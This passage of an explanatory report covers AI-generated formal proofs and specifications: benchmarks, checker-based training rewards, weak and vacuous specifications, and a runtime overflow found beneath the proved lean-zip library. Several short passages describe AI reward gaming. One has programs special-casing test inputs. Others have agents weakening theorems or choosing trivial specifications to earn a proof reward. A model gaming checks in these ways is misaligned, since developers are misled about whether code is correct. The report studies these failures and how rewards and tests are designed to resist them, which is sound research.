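A high score on short tasks doesn't show how a model would do on a large project. Galois, a company that specializes in verification, writes in *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* that existing benchmarks have shown models struggle to find invariants, divide a proof into manageable parts, repair proofs and reason over long projects. Galois wants new benchmarks to include programs that interact with an operating system, code that keeps changing and requirements that are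 ambiguous. It also wants them kept private, because published proofs may be in a model's training data. A memorized proof is still valid, but a high score based on memorized proofs doesn't predict success on new code.

In Luu's comparison of testing techniques, the agents had to decide what to prove, and they mostly proved facts that had little to do with the likely bugs. A benchmark that supplies the specification doesn't measure how well agents make that choice.

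### Using the checker's verdict as a reward

A proof checker can also supply a verifiable reward for training. The best-known example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that Google DeepMind (2024) used to attempt problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. For each statement, AlphaProof searches for a proof or disproof in Lean. The language model that guides the search then trains on every one that Lean accepts, which helps it with harder statements. Nature Asia reports that the system trained on 80 million statements that software had translated into formal language.

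Looking for disproofs as well makes bad training data less harmful. If the translation turns a true statement into a false one, the model can still learn by disproving it. AlphaProof also continued training during the competition, generating variations of each problem and learning from their proofs until it could solve the original.

The same loop can work for code if the statement to prove or disprove is "this program meets this specification". A proof would earn a reward, and so would a disproof, which amounts to finding a bug. This avoids the main fault of test-based rewards, which is that a program can earn them by passing a few chosen inputs. For example, the version of `largest` that special-cases [-5, -2] would earn no reward.

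Two problems would remain. If the model could write its own specification, it could choose one that is trivial to prove, so the specification must come from elsewhere. The reward is also all-or-nothing, so a model that never completes a proof learns nothing from its attempts. Splitting a large proof into smaller statements helps, because the checker can confirm each one separately.

### Will proof become routine?

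Kleppmann argues that the obstacle has been economic. Developers verify a program only when its bugs would cost more than the proof, and for most software they would not. Much of the cost of bugs also falls on users rather than developers. If models make proofs cheap, verification will be worth the cost for many more programs. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that AI coding increases demand for verification, since developers no longer fully understand the programs their agents write.

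The projects described so far give a rough idea of the change:

| Project | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, by hand | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Move borrow checker | 39,000 | 27 working days |
| Signal harness | about 6.5 million | four weeks |
| 239 fuzz-test entry points | about 180 million | a few weeks |
| RISC-V interpreter | 1,859, including the program | 30 minutes |

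The line counts don't show which proof achieved more. The seL4 proof establishes that a kernel does what its specification requires, a far stronger result than the absence of crashes, and machine-written proofs are often longer than necessary. The times also exclude the cost of computing and the years people spent developing the tools. Even so, no team of experts could have written 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks.

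Proof tools have to become faster. Before creating Lean, Leonardo de Moura built the SMT solver Z3, which Microsoft used to find thousands of defects. Z3 was less suitable for proving whole programs correct because small edits to the code could break the proofs. Lean avoids that problem, but in a test devised by a Google engineer, its processing time grew faster than the program's length. Lean's developers have built a new framework in which time grows in proportion to length, at least up to 1,000 repetitions of a small block of code. A verifier that used to be about three times slower than Dafny is now faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. The developers write that without this work, verifying something as large as Signal would be too slow.

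Keeping a proof valid while programmers change the code is also becoming easier. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in Rust and verifying it in Lean as engineers add optimizations for particular processors. A team member reports that they verify code faster than they can write it. Cryptography suits this approach unusually well because its functions have exact mathematical definitions, and what they compute rarely changes.

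Many older languages aren't ready for proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, which many organizations still depend on and which may lack both a formal semantics and the tools to reason with one. Proofs about machine code avoid this problem but require a model of the processor. The essay also warns that developers may not switch to a verified replacement for a library unless it is fast and compatible enough.

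Programs that do several things at once are harder to verify because the proof has to cover every order in which their operations might interleave. In 2026, researchers did this for xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. They used Rocq to prove that its compiled kernel maintains its essential properties on a machine with eight processor cores, whatever the order of events and even if the power goes off and on. But xv6 is tiny compared with Linux, and a commercial web browser or phone operating system is larger still.

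For some developers, the main benefit so far is that writing a formal description exposes bugs. In an example discussed in *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize a software toolkit. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, including some timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct. The model chose what to describe and which details to leave out, and nobody had checked those choices.

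In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. Before anyone tries to prove anything about a copy, software tests it against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. An agent that did not write the copy then reviews the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. One of them calculates how many numbers a range contains, and every proof about it assumes that the step between numbers is not zero. The project produced 418 bug reports, of which about 55 concern ordinary Python code that can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

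Proofs can replace a great deal of testing, but developers still need tests to find out whether the mathematical model behaves like the real program, and to check software that nobody can specify completely. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, with a simple job that engineers can define exactly, while a user interface is like the seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. A developer could prove that a payment form never submits the same order twice, but can only learn whether customers understand the form by watching them use it.

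## What can still be wrong with a program that has been proved correct?

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and the specification may ask for too little. This Dafny version of `largest` still starts `best` at 0, yet it passes the verifier:

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures forall x :: x in xs ==> x <= best
{
  best := 0;
  for i := 0 to |xs|
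    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> xs[j] <= best
  {
    if xs[i] > best { best := xs[i]; }
  }
}
```

The postcondition does not require the result to be in the list, so Dafny verifies the method even though it returns 0 on [-5, -2]. A program that added up the absolute values of all the elements would meet the same specification. Adding the clause `ensures best in xs` makes Dafny reject the method.

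A proof is also worthless if no input can satisfy the precondition. If the precondition were `|xs| < 0`, every program would be correct whatever the postcondition required, because no list has a negative length. Tolmach and Klaus give a mathematical example from *FaithformBench* (2026). A model had to formalize a deliberately wrong step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable.

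Weak specifications also hinder other proofs, because a verifier checks each caller using only the called function's specification. For example, a caller that looks up the position of the largest element needs a guarantee that the value returned is in the list. The specification above doesn't provide one, even if the code is right.

### Running tests on a specification

Developers can test a specification much as they test a program. They take an input, list some right and wrong outputs, and check which ones the specification allows. For the input [-5, -2], four possible postconditions of `largest` give these results:

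| Postcondition | -2 (right) | 0 (wrong) | -5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no element exceeds the result | allows | allows | rejects |
| the result is in the list | allows | rejects | allows |
| both of these | allows | rejects | rejects |
| the result is the largest of 0 and the elements | rejects | allows | rejects |

A model might write the last postcondition if it worked from the faulty code.

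Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, applied this method to 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. They extended Verus, the verifier for Rust, to run specifications on concrete cases, including "hacks", which are inputs that competitors wrote to break each other's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every case for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models of spring 2026 did so for 51.1% to 57.8%. The hacks exposed faults that the official tests missed. A language model acting as judge overlooked 26% of the faulty specifications that the tests caught.

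Preconditions need their own tests, because a specification can get a perfect score based only on outputs even when its precondition is wrong. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a specification. It allows every right output and rejects every wrong one in its tests, but its precondition excludes all the inputs the program was supposed to handle.

### How often are generated specifications too weak?

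The simplest failure is not specifying what the program should do. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used the prompt from an earlier project to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Python programs by way of Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts on HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, probably because the example in the prompt had none. Dafny had confirmed that these programs were well formed and would terminate, but had proved nothing general about their results.

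Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified Rust programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust. The second benchmark provides more direct evidence of weak specifications. Of the 1,316 programs there that had a proof and also passed their tests, only 40.7% passed further checks that examined the specification itself.

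Another way to judge a specification is to compare it with a trusted one. Let Q be the generated postcondition and Q₀ the reference. If Q ⇒ Q₀ fails, Q allows something the reference forbids, and if Q₀ ⇒ Q fails, Q requires something the reference doesn't. For the weak specification of `largest`, only Q ⇒ Q₀ fails. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used Verus to try to prove such implications in both directions, for preconditions as well as postconditions. It also tested the specifications on examples and checked for preconditions that are always false and postconditions that are always true.

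They applied these checks to 13,716 generated files, each containing a program, a specification and a proof. Only 42.3% of the files that Verus accepted passed all three checks. One faulty specification had the same omission as ours for `largest`. The function had to return a shortest list from a collection, but the specification constrained only the length of the result. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would have allowed [9].

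The true share of good specifications is probably higher than 42.3%, because failing to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ. Some of the reference specifications were also faulty. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious ones and found likely defects in 36. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed to match it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

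Weak specifications, which allow wrong outputs, may be less of a problem on short tasks. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 or earlier on writing Rocq specifications for HumanEval. The most common failure was invalid Rocq code. Whenever a specification passed on all the right outputs, the study's checks found no wrong output that it allowed. But a specification passed only if a model could prove that it accepted each right output, and the best model could do this for just 30.5% of the specifications that human experts had written, so the specifications that passed were probably among the simplest.

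### Rewarding specifications that rule out impossible results

In *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a finished Dafny program and has to write its specification and loop invariants. A verifier's verdict is a poor reward for writing specifications, because the postcondition `ensures true` passes for any program that terminates without errors. *SpecRL* therefore adds a reward for specifications that reject results the program can never produce.

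To build the test cases, another language model proposes inputs, and the program runs on them to give the real outputs. The language model then suggests wrong outputs that a weak specification might allow. The programs always return the same output for the same input, so each altered pair is impossible. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a method that returns the largest element of an array, or -1 if the array is empty:

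| Input | Real output | Impossible output | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | the sum of the elements |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | an arbitrary large number |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | an element, but not the largest |
| [] | -1 | 99 | the empty array is easy to forget |

If a specification covers only non-empty arrays and requires only that no element exceed the result, it rules out just one of the four outputs, 3. Also requiring the result to be in the array rules out 14 and 100. The output 99 remains possible until the specification also defines the result for an empty array.

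The reward is 0.05 for an answer that contains code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, another 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more in proportion to the share of impossible outputs that the specification rejects. The weak specification would score 0.625 and the improved one 0.875. A model gets nothing if it changes the program, assumes what it should prove, or writes a trivial specification such as `ensures true`.

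Huang and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 232 longer programs. With eight attempts per program, the largest model verified 16.8% of the programs, up from 11.2%, and rejected 27.0% of impossible outputs, up from 21.4%. The relative gains are large, but the model still failed on most programs. The two parts of the reward also depend on each other. When the researchers stopped rewarding verification in a smaller model, it rejected more impossible outputs but verified fewer programs than before training.

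They also tried a reward for writing a specification at least as strong as the one in the dataset, which lowered the largest model's rejection rate to 20.0%. Such a reward can stop encouraging stronger specifications too early. For example, one program reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The dataset's specification requires only that a matching item exists if the answer is "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would satisfy it. The model trained on this reward added a requirement for the first item in the list, which was already enough to earn the full reward. The SpecRL model wrote a specification that covers every item and both answers.

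SpecRL measures how closely a specification describes the program, and the program may be wrong. The faulty `largest` returns 0 for [-5, -2], so the correct answer, -2, counts as an impossible output. The reward would then favour a specification that forbids -2.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often models copy a bug in this way. They gave three models a written task and a program for it, without saying whether the program was right, and asked for a specification in ACSL, a language for specifying C programs. For 903 wrong programs, each model produced a specification faithful to the task about a quarter of the time. Across all three models, the verifier accepted a wrong program in 185 of the 2,709 attempts, or about 7%. In 111 of these, the specification copied the bug, and in the other 74 it was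 too weak to rule the bug out. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so they might do better with it on. The classification of specifications relied on tests and agreed only moderately with human judgement.

### A bug beneath a proved program

Even a good theorem covers only part of what happens when a program runs. In an experiment at the nonprofit that develops Lean, Claude agents rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved properties of the new version, called lean-zip. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) presents the main theorem, which is that compressing any data smaller than 1 GB, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original. The 1 GB limit came from how the agents built the proof. In a version that Lean (2026) presented in June, the caller chooses a maximum output size instead, and the theorem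 covers all data up to that size.

This theorem would also hold for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged. It covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker would send a malformed file. The agents also proved further properties and ran zlib's test suite, which gives some assurance that the library follows the real format.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a 2026 attempt to find bugs in lean-zip. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on software it knew to be verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105.8 million runs. The fuzzers found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code but did find two other bugs.

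One bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes. The computer keeps this sum in 64 bits, so if *n* is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may read in far more data than that, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger the bug. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

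The other bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proved any theorems. The reader did not check the size given in the header, so a tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Similarly, the mistranslations Csmith found in CompCert were all outside the proved part.

The theorem is still true despite the runtime bug, because it is about functions defined in Lean, where adding 24 to a number always makes it larger. Users run a compiled version of those functions, which behaves like them only if the software and hardware underneath work as expected. These are part of the trusted base, which is everything we rely on without having proved it correct. For lean-zip, it includes Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, as well as the Lean compiler, the runtime, a C compiler, the operating system and the processor. Comparing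 several independent kernels would catch a mistake in checking the proof but not the runtime bug, because all of them could correctly accept this theorem.

The Lean developers repaired the runtime quickly. They released the fix on 14 April in version 4.29.1 (Lean's release notes, 2026) and on the same day for the older 4.28 series. The repaired code now reports that memory has run out, and added checks should turn similar overflows into crashes. A crash is usually much less dangerous than overwritten memory, but it can still take a service offline. The archive reader needs a separate fix that checks whether the size in the header fits the file.

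Proofs about machine code, as in Anthropic's project on 123 libraries, do not rely on the compiler being correct. In a project described by zkSecurity, agents also avoid compilers for ordinary languages by writing RISC-V instructions directly, which they then prove correct in Lean.

### When the model differs from the real system

A proof about an inaccurate model of a processor or program may not apply to the real one, as CompCert's incomplete description of the PowerPC processor showed. When language models write the formal model themselves, it can differ even more from the real system. Tolmach and Klaus report an example in which Claude had to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a method for several computers to agree on shared data. Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. A model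 of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of computers, kept old votes in a set, whereas the real program overwrites them. On such tasks, leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal model by fixed rules, preferably with a proof that the translator is correct. Fixing an error in a rule then corrects every translation that uses it. If a language model does the translation, developers can at least compare the formal model with the original code by differential testing. This may miss some differences, but it would have a good chance of exposing a mistake like the one with ZooKeeper's votes.

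Other faults concern properties that nobody thought to state. Suppose a function compares a password with the stored one character by character and stops at the first mismatch. It can meet the specification "return true exactly when the two are equal", but its running time reveals how many characters were right, a leak called a timing side channel. De Moura describes how a similar leak could expose a secret key in encryption software, and argues that a proof could rule it out. Such a proof needs a model that covers time and memory access, because a model of results alone doesn't distinguish a fast comparison from a slow one.

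A proof of correctness also doesn't guarantee speed. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder for the Zstandard format written in Lean. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove that its decoding tables have the right size and structure, but the decoder runs ten times slower than the standard one. In Lean, a small edit can make a program far slower by forcing it to copy a large array, and a theorem about the tables would still hold after such an edit.

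### Has the bottleneck moved from proof to specification?

Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, argued in September 2026 that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and about which model. Their example is a queue shared by several parts of a program. Before proving anything, somebody has to decide whether the theorem should be about memory safety, the order of items, or whether one part can block another. They must also decide whether a request for memory can fail. A checker can't make these choices. Rewarding an agent for finishing a proof also gives it an incentive to weaken the theorem rather than find the bug.

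de Moura had made a related prediction in February, that specification would become the core work of engineering. The same essay maintains that nobody can game a proof, because it covers every input. That holds if the theorem is fixed in advance, but Tolmach and Klaus's warning applies when the agent can choose the theorem.

Proving programs correct still takes a lot of effort in some settings. In the study of C programs by Wang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was given both the task and a correct program, but only 25% of its specifications led to a successful proof. The model had one attempt and the verifier had 30 seconds, while the large projects of autumn 2026 had weeks. The argument therefore applies better to well-funded projects with strong models than to everyday programming.

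One response is to let a model write the proof but have a person approve the specification. This can save a lot of reading, as in AlphaProof Code's work on Signal. De Moura suggests making the specification easier to read by writing it as a slow program that is obviously correct. For `largest`, the specification could be "sort the list and take the last element", and the proof would show that the faster program always gives the same answer. Programmers could review such a specification without learning formal logic.

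Human reviewers can still approve something that is wrong, however, as the defective references in *VerusEval* show. They may also disagree about what the program should do. De Moura notes that a specification for a voting system or a medical device involves values as well as logic. People still have to choose those values, and writing the specification down makes their choices public.

Running tests against the specification can catch some errors that a reviewer misses. A reviewer might overlook the missing clause in `largest`, but a single test that pairs the input [-5, -2] with the wrong output 0 would expose it. Agarwal and colleagues found that fewer specifications passed as they added more varied tests, so a small suite makes specifications look better than they are.

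A third approach is to prove properties that need little interpretation. "The program never crashes" means nearly the same thing for an image decoder as for an XML reader, so Anthropic could apply it to many libraries. Proving a similar theorem about lean-zip's archive reader would have required dealing with the oversized header. The specification would need to include a realistic limit on available memory, but it wouldn't need to define what a ZIP file means.
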